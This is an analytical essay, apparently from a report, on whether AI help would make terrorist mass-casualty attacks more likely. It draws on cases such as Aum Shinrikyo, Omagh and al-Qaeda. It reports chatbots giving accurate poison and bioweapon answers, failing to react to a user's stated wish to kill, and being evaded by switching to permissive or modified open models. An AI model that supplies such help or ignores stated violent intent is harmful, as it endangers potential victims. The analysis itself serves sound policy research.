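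American cases suggest that groups are indeed caught sooner than individuals. On average, lone attackers were arrested about 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. If arrests came at a constant rate, a group would have about a 37 percent chance of avoiding arrest for a year, and a lone attacker about an 83 percent chance. These figures happen to be close to those in the table for twenty people and three people, respectively, though the real groups were probably much smaller than twenty.

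The averages overstate how much working alone, by itself, helps an attacker avoid arrest. A few people who evaded capture for a very long time, such as Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs for 17 years, can raise the average for lone attackers. Some arrests come after an attack, so the figures reflect skill at escaping as well as secrecy beforehand. A lone attacker may also take longer because there is nobody to share the work. AI would shorten that work, so the attack would come sooner and there would be less time to discover it.

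### Doubters

Collaborators can stop a plot without going to the police. Five days before the sarin attack, Aum members left briefcases in a Tokyo subway station that were meant to release botulinum toxin. Kyle Olson reported in *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* (1999) that the member responsible for filling them apparently had qualms and used something harmless instead. If this is true, one doubter prevented an attack that the cult's leaders had ordered, although it may have failed anyway because Aum had probably never produced an effective toxin. The leaders switched to sarin, and all five men who carried it onto the trains went through with the attack, including a doctor who later said he had hesitated.

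Members with doubts do not reliably stop a plot, and groups can push people forward as well as hold them back. Someone who would give up alone may continue because friends are watching. Groups like Aum also drive out or frighten the people most likely to object. Still, a larger plot needs more people to keep agreeing, and a scientist with a career and a family has more reasons to withdraw than a young recruit.

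A person working alone with AI does not have to persuade anyone else to help. The model might object, but the user can close the conversation and start another, whereas a friend who notices that something is wrong can keep asking about it. Chatbots sometimes fail to react at all. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, mentions a user who obtained detailed instructions for making a poison and then expressed a wish to kill his or her parents. A human chemist who heard this would probably have alerted someone.

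### AI companies as witnesses

When a company runs the model on its own computers, a plotter who uses it risks exposure, much as they would by taking on another collaborator. The model can refuse to help, the company can keep records of the requests, and its staff can ban the plotter or call the police, whereas a library book poses none of these problems.

On the numbers above, a group that replaced 17 of its 20 members with AI would raise its chance of staying secret for a year from 0.36 to 0.86. To cancel that gain, the company would need about a 0.58 chance of exposing the group each year. A company with a lower chance could still hinder the group, because refusals make the AI's help worse and a ban interrupts the work. But if the risk of being reported were small, the plotters would be far safer with a chatbot than with 17 accomplices.

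Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies ban users far more readily than they report them. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July report in The Wall Street Journal that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons and biological weapons. Most of the questions concerned poisons, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers such cases to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

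Many of these people were presumably curious, testing the model or writing fiction, and police could do little with hundreds of vague reports. But OpenAI has to judge who is dangerous from text alone, and if it is wrongly lenient, a would-be attacker is banned and warned but can still try another model.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI over such a judgement. In February 2026 an attacker killed several people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, including at a school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, reports the province's allegation that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. The complaint also alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert them, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has tested these claims, and Sharma notes that no court has applied this kind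 of duty to warn to an AI company. The case did not involve CBRN weapons, but an AI company could face the same decision about an attacker planning to use them.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of its own cases in September 2026, describing five investigations into biological research that could have supported weapons development. The users were working scientists, many with links to state institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It banned the accounts in all five cases but reports passing findings to government authorities in only one.

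That case began in May 2026, when a safety filter blocked a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. It banned the associated accounts and told governments and other AI developers about the case. The platform's operator was back within days and later used more permissive models for the requests that Claude refused. Some of the traffic came through a service that kept no records of content, leaving Anthropic less to examine.

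The operator had technical skill and paying customers, so most terrorists would probably struggle to recover as quickly. But the case shows that a ban is a weak penalty when other models are available. The safeguards worked better in another of the five cases. A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, which the company estimates gave limited help.

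As of August 2026, no law in the United States directly required companies to report users like these, according to Digi.no. Federal law does require online services to report child abuse material when they find it, and Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the national clearinghouse in the second half of 2025. Child abuse images are much easier to recognise than a plan to make a weapon, so a similar duty for weapons would need a clear threshold.

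The reporting duties that legislators have adopted or proposed mostly do not cover users' requests for help with weapons. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that require incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law covers events such as catastrophic harm or a developer's loss of control over a model, so a request for help with a weapon would not normally count. In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. It would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, but the examples that PYMNTS lists are of misbehaviour by models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk. Another bill, which would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous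 models, also includes incident reporting, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In Canada, British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

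None of these duties would apply to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Once a developer has released a model openly, anyone can download it, and nobody else can see the questions or cut off access. Pearl points out that people can also modify these models to stop them refusing, although researchers are working on ways to prevent this. Some developers train open models on the answers of more advanced ones, and Anthropic warns that dangerous abilities can carry over this way without the safeguards. A plotter who can run an open model gets a specialist's knowledge with no added risk of betrayal, but still has to approach suppliers for the materials, and any of them may call the police.

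## Loss of supporters and fear of retaliation

A group with the skill, confidence and people for a mass-casualty attack might still lose its supporters by carrying one out, and governments might set out to destroy it. Both risks arise mainly if the attack succeeds, because few people abandon a movement over a plot that kills nobody, and governments respond to such a plot much less forcefully.

### The argument from supporters

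The argument that supporters restrain a group has three premises:

1. The group depends on a constituency.
2. The constituency would condemn indiscriminate slaughter.
3. The group's leaders know this.

Forest argues that after a massacre, sympathisers might come to see a group's members as deranged murderers rather than fighters for a just cause. He thinks the most worrying groups have learned from earlier groups' mistakes and take this risk into account. But any of these assumptions can be false for a particular group.

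### The Omagh bombing

On August 15, 1998, the Real IRA, which had broken away from the Provisional IRA over its ceasefire, set off a car bomb in the centre of Omagh, Northern Ireland. The bomb killed 29 people, more than any other attack in Northern Ireland since the conflict began. According to Melaugh's *Chronology following the Omagh Bomb, 15 August 1998*, somebody had telephoned a misleading warning, and the police directed people towards the bomb.

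The constituency did condemn the killings. Within three days the Real IRA denied that it had meant to kill anyone and suspended its operations. A week after the bombing another republican group, the Irish National Liberation Army, declared a ceasefire. *Inside The Real IRA*, published that month in the Irish magazine Magill, reported US Congressman Peter King as saying that Irish Americans had been giving the dissidents a negligible amount of money and would now give "nothing at all".

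The leaders showed less foresight. In early September the Real IRA announced a full ceasefire, and McKittrick (1998), in *Real IRA ends its deadly campaign*, described the group as in disarray and unprepared for the public's reaction. Yet a member of its executive told Magill that he opposed car bombs because they were indiscriminate. He expected a severe setback but thought the group could survive it, as the Provisionals' political leaders had survived the outcry over their 1987 bombing in Enniskillen. The leaders seem to have understood that civilian deaths would lose them support, and presumably denied any intention to kill for that reason, but they still used a weapon that could easily kill civilians.

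The first premise has the least support. The Irish Times' *Where now for McKevitt's allies?* reports that the splinter groups resumed their attacks after "disgust waned." The Real IRA bombed targets in London, although The Independent's *Republicans* found that none of the dissident groups had won appreciable support. The Real IRA carried out hundreds of smaller attacks before merging with three other groups in 2012 to form the New IRA, according to Mapping Militants' *Real Irish Republican Army*.

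The New IRA is still active, although public support for armed resistance is minuscule. *The IRA are back* (O'Doherty, 2026) links the group to three bomb incidents in the first seven months of 2026. Many of the movement's members come from families with a long history in it and regard unpopularity as part of the struggle. A leading member of Saoradh, the party associated with the group, told O'Doherty that militants saw their role as keeping the "torch burning" until the public came round. The New IRA's constituency is a few families and networks whose loyalty doesn't depend on public opinion.

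Supporters can also withdraw their approval without helping the police. Local republicans never gave investigators information that would help convict the Omagh bombers, according to The Irish Times.

The Real IRA never again killed as many people as it had in Omagh. The backlash may have made it more careful, but policing may also explain this, since the police had foiled ten of its fourteen known operations before it suspended its campaign. McKittrick lists three pressures behind the ceasefire: the police with their new emergency laws, public disapproval, and threats from the mainstream IRA. These reinforced one another, because people were angry enough to accept the new laws despite their usual concerns about human rights. Nobody can say how much the loss of support would have achieved without the other pressures.

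### The Tamil Tigers' chlorine attack

The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka until the army defeated them in 2009. They depended heavily on Tamils abroad, so they had a strong reason to avoid losing supporters. Small Wars Journal's *Chemical Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors in Combat* (2026) puts their income at $200 million to $300 million a year and mentions offices or cells in at least 54 countries.

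In June 1990 about 300 Tigers besieged a camp at East Kiran held by 60 soldiers. On the last day, as a relief column approached, they apparently cut open drums of chlorine stolen from a paper mill and let the wind carry the gas to the camp. Some soldiers collapsed, but others breathed through wet T-shirts, and then the wind changed. IDSA's *Chemical Weapons in Sri Lanka* cites Peter Chalk, an expert on the Tigers, as saying that most of the gas blew back onto the attackers. Small Wars Journal reports no casualties beyond the men who were briefly incapacitated, whereas Forest reports 60 injured, which is the size of the whole garrison.

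The Tigers seem to have rarely, if ever, used chemical weapons again. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman argued in *The First Non-State Use of a Chemical Weapon in Warfare* (2009) that they turned to chlorine because they were short of arms and gave it up to keep Tamils' support.

That may be right, but the gas also worked badly, which is reason enough to abandon it. The attack is not a test of the second premise either, because the victims were soldiers and nobody died. The same constituency kept supporting the Tigers through years of suicide bombings, some of which killed many civilians.

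The Tigers may not have stopped. Some accounts list later attacks, including two with chlorine in 1995. IDSA finds no strong evidence that either side used chemical weapons in the war, but it describes a plan by the Tigers to disable Sri Lankan troops with chemicals after the Tigers lost the city of Jaffna in 1995. If that plan existed, fear for their reputation had not stopped them from planning to use such weapons. Much of this information comes from a government at war with the Tigers, so the case is weak evidence either way.

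### The Islamic State and its predecessor

The Islamic State published films of its men beheading hostages and, in 2015, burning a captured Jordanian pilot alive. Tens of thousands of foreigners joined it anyway. Many of them knew how brutal the group was, and some were probably attracted by the brutality, so the second premise was false for an important part of its supporters. The first premise was only partly true, because the group took money by force from the people it ruled and did not need their approval. In March 2024 its Afghan affiliate claimed responsibility for a massacre at a concert hall near Moscow. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Terrorists on the Rampage* cites the Russian authorities' count of 143 dead.

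The group's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had lost supporters and territory because of similar behaviour. In a 2005 letter that American officials published, Ayman al-Zawahiri warned its leader that ordinary Muslims would never find scenes of slaughtered hostages acceptable. That November its bombers killed about 60 people at hotels in Amman. The Pew Research Center found in *The Great Divide* (2006) that the share of Jordanians with confidence in Osama bin Laden had fallen from 60 percent to 24 percent in a year. Sunni tribes in Iraq then turned on al-Qaeda in Iraq and helped American forces drive it out of much of the country.

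Zawahiri's letter is good evidence for the third premise, at least for al-Qaeda's central leaders. But the backlash did not destroy al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became far more powerful under a new name and no less cruel. Constituencies clearly can punish a group for slaughter, but this works best on groups that want a broad following, and a group may respond by finding different followers.

### Which aims biological weapons serve

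A 2024 article in *Studies in Conflict & Terrorism* distinguishes four aims a terrorist group may have: mobilisation (winning support), intimidation (frightening people into compliance), attrition (wearing an enemy down) and annihilation (destroying the enemy). It argues that biological weapons are a poor substitute for conventional ones when a group pursues either of the first two aims, because they are harder to get and use and would probably cause a severe public backlash. Groups pursuing attrition or annihilation have more reason to want them, especially as the technical barriers fall.

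If the article is right, AI assistance would do more to tempt groups that want attrition or annihilation than groups that want to win people over, because it could make the weapons easier to get but would not prevent the backlash against using them.

Groups do not always choose the weapon that suits their aims, though. The article classes the Islamic State's 2014 work on botulinum toxin for attacks in Europe as probably an attempt at intimidation, an aim that biological weapons are supposed to serve badly. Many groups also have several aims. Harmouch describes al-Qaeda's strategy as exhausting its enemies and quotes its delighted commentary on the economic damage from COVID-19, both of which sound like attrition. But al-Qaeda also wants Muslims to follow it, and a contagious disease would kill many of them.

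### What retaliation can take away

A government that wants revenge can attack a group's territory, its leaders, and the states that sponsor or shelter it. After September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda lost its Afghan haven, many of its leaders, and the protection of the Taliban, who were out of power for twenty years.

Forest thinks this should be a lesson for any group considering a CBRN attack. He finds very few cases of a group attempting something it knew would lead directly to its own destruction if it succeeded, and he argues that long-established groups with entrenched leaders have the most to lose. But al-Qaeda was fairly well established in 2001, and fear of retaliation did not stop it because bin Laden misjudged how the United States would respond. A threat deters only leaders who expect it to be carried out, and the invasion of Afghanistan has given leaders more reason to expect that.

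Retaliation can also win back supporters whom an attack has driven away. O'Doherty recalls that Dubliners spat at the captured rebels after the Easter Rising of 1916 failed. The British then shot the rebels' leaders, and opinion swung towards the rebels. A group that expects a clumsy and brutal response may count on this, in which case the loss of supporters and the threat of retaliation both deter it less.

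A group with a visible headquarters and a hostile neighbour risks punishment for pursuing such a weapon, even if the weapon never works. Forest suggests that Hezbollah would attract a lot of hostile attention, especially from Israel, merely for possessing the ingredients.

Al-Qaeda again has havens in Afghanistan that it could lose. Harmouch treats them as a danger because they could hide experiments, but the United States could also bomb them. The Taliban lost power after al-Qaeda's September 11 attacks, so they have a strong reason to keep such experiments from going far. Havens make a group both more capable and easier to deter, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

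### Saif al-Adel and weapons as a deterrent

Some militants want weapons of mass destruction in order to deter retaliation. In a book published in July 2023, Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, argued that only such weapons could deter America, Europe, Russia and others. He considered possession essential, but "their use depended on the actions of the enemy", in Harmouch's translation. Nuclear states describe their own arsenals in similar terms. If al-Adel meant it, al-Qaeda might not use a working weapon, at least until an enemy did something al-Qaeda had threatened to punish.

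There are several reasons for doubt. In the same book, al-Adel recommended poisoning wells and contaminating food to sicken enemy forces. Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a senior colleague who was sheltering with him in Iran, wrote in 2020 that al-Qaeda wanted tactical nuclear weapons to use on American soil. These texts are also propaganda, so they show what the leaders want readers to believe, and leaders who talk about deterrence may only want to look like statesmen.

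The strategy is also hard to carry out, because the group could deter its enemies only by showing that it had a weapon, and they might then attack at once to destroy it. Without the army and border that allow a state to survive this period, al-Qaeda would have to rely on nobody finding the weapon.

Chechen rebels did something similar on a small scale in 1995, when they planted dynamite and radioactive caesium in a Moscow park. Their commander, Shamil Basayev, told Russian journalists where to look, which showed what the rebels could do without killing anyone. It is a rare case of a group that had a radiological device in place and chose to advertise it instead of setting it off. Fear of Russian reprisals may have had little to do with that choice, since Russia was already destroying Chechen cities, and the device could not have killed many people anyway.

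### Deterring groups without territory

A group that holds no territory gives a retaliating state less to target. After 2001, many people concluded that such terrorists could not be deterred. A literature review by the research firm NSI (2024) describes how scholars responded by extending deterrence theory from states to violent groups, their factions and their individual supporters. A financier, for example, may have a business and a family and want to live, even if the bomber does not care about dying.

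Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005) that governments can also threaten what a group hopes to achieve. Their main case was the southern Philippines, where a separatist movement that wanted a deal with the government had good reason to keep its distance from al-Qaeda's allies. Such a threat does not deter a group whose demands the government would never consider granting.

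The Real IRA held no territory, but its members could be found and threatened individually. According to McKittrick, mainstream IRA men visited scores of its members and supporters during one 90-minute period after the Omagh bombing, and reportedly told some that they would be shot if they continued. A senior IRA figure visited the man regarded as the group's leader. The Real IRA's ceasefire followed about a week later. O'Doherty mentions suggestions that MI5 uses a milder form of intimidation today, sending members greeting cards to remind them how exposed they are.

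So groups without territory can be deterred if somebody knows who belongs to them. But governments can threaten little that matters to an unknown cell that has no sponsor, makes no negotiable demands and doesn't expect to survive.

Governments also try to discourage attacks by making them likely to fail, which scholars call deterrence by denial. AI assistance could weaken this deterrent directly by improving the attacker's chance of success. Threats of punishment, by contrast, do not depend on the attack being difficult.

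### What AI assistance changes

AI assistance would not reduce the harm that backlash or retaliation does to a terrorist group. It would make both more likely by improving an attack's odds of success, which is why greater ability can deter some groups.

However, fear of losing supporters or provoking retaliation does not stop a group from misjudging how many people an attack will kill. The Real IRA's leaders apparently did not decide to kill 29 people, and a Provisional source told Magill that "no one thought it was going to be as bad as that". A group that wanted a frightening but limited chemical attack might ask a chatbot to improve a crude device and kill many more people than it intended. Its supporters would desert it, but only after those people had died.

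AI might also reduce the loss of support or the retaliation that a group expects, by helping it hide its responsibility, letting it rely on online followers instead of a broad constituency, or giving it weapons precise enough to spare its own side.

### Hiding responsibility

Neither supporters nor governments can punish a group they do not suspect. Biological attacks can be hard to trace even when the attackers have no help from AI. When followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984, officials at first blamed careless restaurant workers, and discovered the attack only after Rajneesh accused his own aides a year later. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters.

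The evidence that AI would make such attacks harder to trace is much weaker. Harmouch says that drones could spread germs or toxins "with plausible deniability", but gives no example of anyone doing so. AI could also help investigators. Ethan Alley and colleagues showed in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution* (2020) that a model could often identify which laboratory had designed a piece of DNA. Their method needs earlier designs from the same laboratory, so it would help little against a newcomer. But if the newcomer had used a company's chatbot, the company might have a record of every question.

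Groups that want credit for an attack lose something by keeping their role secret. In the earlier worked example, one movement's backlash outweighs its gains. Suppose half of the 100 points it would gain from success depend on people knowing it was responsible, and it suffers the 120-point backlash only if it is blamed. Its best conventional attack is worth 20 points.

| Chance that the movement gets the blame | Value of an attempt with AI |
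|---|---|
| 100% | −21 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 25% | 21 |
| 0% | 35 |

The movement would attempt the attack once it thought its chance of being blamed was below about 27 percent. Without AI's help in making the weapon work, an attempt would be worth −17 even if the movement were certain to stay anonymous. Concealment is therefore a serious objection in principle, because it could remove a motive-based restraint, but it could do so only for a group that already expected the weapon to work.

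Few leaders could be that confident of escaping blame. Bin Laden publicly denied responsibility for the September 11 attacks within days, and the United States invaded Afghanistan anyway. After an attack that killed thousands, governments would face great pressure to act on suspicion, and a group that had spent years announcing its interest in such weapons would be one of the first suspects. Its members might also reveal the group's role or want to boast about it.

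### Online followings

The idea that a group can manage without broad support has the best evidence of the three. The Islamic State recruited across the world, partly online, among people who approved of acts that most Muslims condemned. The New IRA survives on a small inherited network. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, notes that right-wing militants celebrate attackers as "saints". A massacre may therefore raise a group's standing among them.

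None of this required AI, but AI could take it further. Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist organisations, expects openly available models to meet terrorists' propaganda needs whatever the large AI companies do. AI may matter more by making smaller teams possible. A group of three needs fewer recruits, less money and fewer safe houses than a group of twenty, so it loses less when the public turns against it. In the decision rule, this would lower B, the harm backlash does to the group, even if the public were just as horrified.

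No known group has replaced a broad constituency with a narrow one because of AI. Online admirers can send money and praise, but unlike neighbours, they can't hide a laboratory, and some of them may be undercover police officers. A movement that hopes to govern people also still needs those people to tolerate it.

### More precise weapons

A group might worry less about losing supporters if a weapon killed only its enemies. Fishman thinks AI's main contribution to terrorism may be discriminate violence, such as cheap drones that choose targets by clothing or skin colour. He points out that many groups calibrate how much violence they use, and he expects attacks with such weapons within a few years. His forecast is plausible for conventional weapons, though he gives no example of such an attack by terrorists.

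Such precision would mostly draw groups away from mass-casualty weapons. A movement that can kill a chosen official from a distance has less reason to risk a massacre. Fishman also suggests that terrorists might use biological agents against crops or livestock, to disrupt a society without destroying it. Such an attack could do great economic damage, but it would not cause mass casualties.

More precise weapons would increase the danger if they could kill thousands, but there is no evidence that AI has given anyone a contagious disease that spares a chosen population. Some groups can already limit the harm to their own side by choosing a distant target and an agent that does not spread. Forest observes that Tamils and Chechens mostly lived apart from the people they were fighting, which might have made an attack on a distant city easier to contemplate. But he expects that a CBRN attack on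 Moscow would provoke massive retaliation against the Chechens, even if the weapon itself harmed few of them.

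## Ideological and moral limits

Some attackers would refuse to kill thousands of strangers even if nobody would ever find out who had done it. Secrecy does not remove a limit that the attacker believes in, though it may remove one that supporters impose. The Aum member who apparently left the toxin out of the briefcases in 1995 may have been acting on a limit of his own, since he was defying his leaders and no outside audience knew what he was doing.

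In the earlier example of a movement that could attack anonymously, an attempt with AI's help was worth 35 points and the best conventional attack 20, so the movement chose the attempt. Suppose its members also believe it is wrong to kill people who have done them no harm, and that this scruple takes 30 points off the value of success. An anonymous success was worth only 50 of the original 100 points, because the other half depended on getting the credit. The attempt is now worth 0.8 × (50 − 30) − 0.2 × 10 − 3, or 11 points, and the movement prefers the conventional attack. Any scruple worth more than about 19 points would change the choice. Better laboratory advice would not remove the scruple, but it would disappear if a preacher convinced the members that the victims deserved to die.

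Outsiders can seldom tell whether a group holds back out of principle or caution. A group that wants public sympathy will describe its caution as principle, and leaders with real scruples may boast about slaughter to attract recruits.

### Whom an ideology allows its followers to kill

People who hope to rule a society need most of it to survive. Those who only want to punish an enemy can accept far more deaths, as long as the weapon spares their own side. Those who want to end a society altogether need neither the society nor their own side to survive.

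| Ideology | Whom followers feel free to kill | What they want for the society they attack | Whether a contagious disease would suit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist and Marxist insurgents | Soldiers, officials and sometimes civilians on the other side | To rule all or part of it | No |
| Al-Qaeda | Citizens of enemy states, and Muslims where it sees no alternative | To punish it, and to rule Muslim lands | Poorly |
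| Far-right accelerationists, who want to hasten society's collapse | Racial and political enemies, and whoever else dies in the collapse | To end it and build another | For some of them |
| Apocalyptic sects | Nearly everyone outside the sect | To end it | Yes |
| Misanthropic eco-extremists | Anyone | To end industrial society, or humanity | Yes |

Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek (2022), in *Going Viral*, made a similar distinction when they asked how COVID-19 had affected terrorists' interest in biological weapons. They thought the pandemic might encourage groups that want drastic global change, while groups with narrower aims would see that a contagious disease kills friends and enemies alike. They expected most Islamist extremists to lose interest in contagious agents, except for those who care less about harming other Muslims. These are expert judgements based on few cases. The Global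 Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, of which only 38 involved biological weapons.

### Nasir al-Fahd's ruling

Jihadists have argued about these limits in writing more than most militants have. In May 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd published their best-known defence of using weapons of mass destruction. The treatise opens with a question from an anonymous internet writer about media reports that al-Qaeda meant to use such weapons against America. The CIA later released it among the files from Osama bin Laden's compound.

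Nasir al-Fahd allowed jihadists to use weapons of mass destruction only if they had no other way to repel their enemies, according to *Nasir al-Fahd's Ruling on WMD*, a summary on Jihadica, a blog about jihadist thought. One of his two arguments was that Muslims may strike an enemy as the enemy has struck them. He claimed that America had directly or indirectly killed ten million Muslims, and that Muslims could therefore kill ten million Americans.

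The second argument applies even if the enemy has never used such weapons. Al-Fahd cited reports of the Prophet's words and deeds that excuse the unintended killing of women and children, allow fighters to burn an enemy's land, and permit the use of catapults, which cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. In answer to objections, he wrote that the ban on killing women and children does not apply when attackers cannot tell them apart from the rest, and that the likely death of some Muslims is no reason to delay a necessary jihad.

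Jihadica points out that the first argument does not follow. If America did not kill the ten million with weapons of mass destruction, a rule about answering in kind does not justify using them.

The ruling still has limits on paper, because it permits an attack only as a last resort and its reciprocity argument caps deaths at ten million. That cap is far too high to restrain anyone with a chemical weapon, but it could matter for a contagious disease, which would not stop at ten million deaths or at America's borders. A strict reader of al-Fahd might therefore accept anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, but reject a pandemic.

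Mainstream scholars disagree with him. *Weapons of mass destruction*, published by Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar Al-Ifta, records a 2009 question about the jihadists' arguments from old rules on human shields, night raids and fire. Egypt's Grand Mufti forbade Muslims to use weapons of mass destruction. Al Arabiya's *Egypt's Grand Mufti bans Muslim use of WMDs* quotes another scholar, Faysal Mawlawi, who made one exception for nuclear retaliation against a nuclear attack. Committed jihadists are unlikely to defer to a state-appointed mufti, but his ruling might influence someone still undecided.

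### Doctrine that follows the leaders

The terrorism researcher Anne Stenersen notes that analysts often cite al-Fahd's ruling as proof of al-Qaeda's intentions. It is much weaker evidence that a religious limit had been holding the group back. By 2003, when the ruling appeared, al-Qaeda had been trying to obtain weapons of mass destruction for about a decade, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Michael Scheuer, who had led the CIA's bin Laden unit, said in 2004 that bin Laden sought the ruling because other Muslims had criticised him for killing so many people on September 11 without enough religious authority. If Scheuer is right, bin Laden needed the ruling more to answer other Muslims than to settle doubts of his own.

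The conditions for using the weapons also kept changing. In November 2001 bin Laden said that al-Qaeda might reply with chemical and nuclear weapons if America used them first. Eighteen months later al-Fahd dropped that condition in his second argument. Other jihadists kept it but said that America had already met it. According to Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, these jihadists claimed that American missiles counted as weapons of mass destruction because they had killed so many people in Afghanistan. The number of permissible deaths changed too. In 2002 al-Qaeda's spokesman claimed a right to kill four million Americans, and a year later al-Fahd arrived at ten million.

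Later texts present the weapons as justified retaliation. According to Harmouch, Abu Muhammad al-Masri wrote in 2020 that "no weapon is exempt", even if international law prohibits it, and cited America's use of depleted uranium and white phosphorus in Iraq. A text that al-Qaeda published in 2022 under the name of its late intelligence chief repeated a slogan from the group's manuals, that a fighter's weapon should be the same as his enemy's. This rule is a limit in principle, but it restrains the leaders very little because they decide what the enemy has done.

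Al-Fahd's views were less fixed than his treatise suggests. In late 2003, after his arrest, Saudi television broadcast his recantation of several rulings, but he later withdrew it. ICT's *Fatwa by Saudi Sheikh Nasser al-Fahd* describes how a militant media activist then smuggled questions to him in prison and brought out his answers.

Doctrine can also move towards restraint. In 2007, writing from an Egyptian prison, Sayyid Imam al-Sharif condemned indiscriminate killing. Al-Qaeda had used his earlier books to train recruits. Ayman al-Zawahiri published a rebuttal of about 200 pages the next year. He evidently thought such arguments could draw followers away from al-Qaeda, but a leader who argues at such length against a limit on killing is unlikely to adopt it.

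Al-Qaeda's leaders argued about these weapons in the 1990s. *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (Wesley, 2005) draws on a manuscript attributed to a member of the group's council. The plan was to acquire the weapons first and decide later whether to use them. The leaders disagreed mostly about consequences, in particular how the victims' governments, possible sympathisers and perhaps some of al-Qaeda's own members would react to an attack. Wesley infers that they had settled the dispute by the time the biological programme was making progress.

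### Whether al-Qaeda avoided contagious weapons

Al-Qaeda reportedly steered its scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. If true, this is the best evidence of a limit it took seriously. The programme's record is consistent with these reports, since its laboratories in Afghanistan worked mainly on anthrax and also on botulinum toxin, neither of which is contagious. By contrast, members of Aum, which had no such limit, travelled to Zaire in the early 1990s, reportedly to look for Ebola.

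But the choice of anthrax has simpler explanations. American officials had publicised its dangers, and beginners could read a large scientific literature on it. Pita and Gunaratna, who used captured letters and interviews with intelligence officers, mention no instruction to avoid contagious diseases. They also quote a 1999 memo in which Zawahiri listed important facts about biological weapons, including that people often notice a germ attack only after some days, which raises the number of victims. He did not mention the danger to Muslims in the passage they quote.

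If there was a limit, it is unclear whether the leaders believed in it or feared how other Muslims would react. Either way, the limit would have redirected the work without stopping it, and AI assistance with a non-contagious weapon would not conflict with it. Dass, who compared al-Qaeda with the Islamic State, attributes both groups' failure to carry out large attacks mainly to a lack of technical ability and difficulty getting materials.

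### Ideologies without a limit

For a few militants, mass death is the purpose of an attack. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that killing people could improve their rebirth, as Robert Jay Lifton describes in *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). A follower who believed this could think of murder as a kindness, so the concern for victims that usually restrains people would have pushed him towards the attack.

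Some environmental extremists reach a similar position without religion. In Chicago in the early 1970s, a small group called RISE wanted to kill most of humanity with biological weapons and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists, according to *Going Viral*. The plan collapsed when recruits informed the authorities. More recently, a Mexican network called Individualists Tending to the Wild has endorsed indiscriminate killing in the name of wild nature, but its known attacks have used guns and crude bombs.

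Accelerationists are more divided. Some expect to rule whatever survives society's collapse and so have a reason to care who dies, while others are mainly interested in the destruction.

A few people believe human extinction would be good because it would end suffering or spare other species. Most of them reject force. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, only asks people not to have children. The man who bombed a Palm Springs fertility clinic in 2025 held related views, but he is a rare exception.

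Very few people who hold any of these beliefs act on them. Aum had tens of thousands of followers, but only a small inner circle worked on its weapons, and most members knew nothing about them. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko estimate that about 99 percent of people with radical opinions never act on them. *Going Viral* describes apocalyptic groups as relatively rare, and those with meaningful capabilities as rarer still.

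### Whether technical help can change belief

Advice about laboratory work doesn't give anyone a reason to think that mass killing is right. In the decision rule, a moral limit lowers the value of success. Technical help does not directly change that value, so it should leave the limit unchanged.

Al-Qaeda's history is a partial counterexample. If Wesley is right that the leaders' reservations faded as the biological programme advanced, growing ability may have weakened their doubts. People who have spent years and a lot of money on a weapon have a motive to find arguments for using it. But the leaders could equally have settled their doubts first and then invested more in the programme. Abu Muhammad al-Masri seemed to expect ability to change things, since he predicted that such weapons would be within reach in a few years and that "at that point, the equation will change."

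Having a real weapon could also give people moral doubts. Approving of a massacre is easy when it cannot happen, and some people who approve in theory would refuse if someone handed them the weapon.

Religious objections to AI itself are unlikely to keep jihadists from using it. After the Islamic State's attack near Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters questioned whether they could use a tool trained on unbelievers' data, according to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. Supporters compromised by blurring the presenter's face in later videos, apparently to respect a ban on imitating God's creations. In June 2025 an article by the group's Afghan branch called using AI a personal religious duty. The branch soon retracted the phrase, perhaps because other jihadists mocked it, but left the rest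 of the article online.

### Chatbots that agree with violent users

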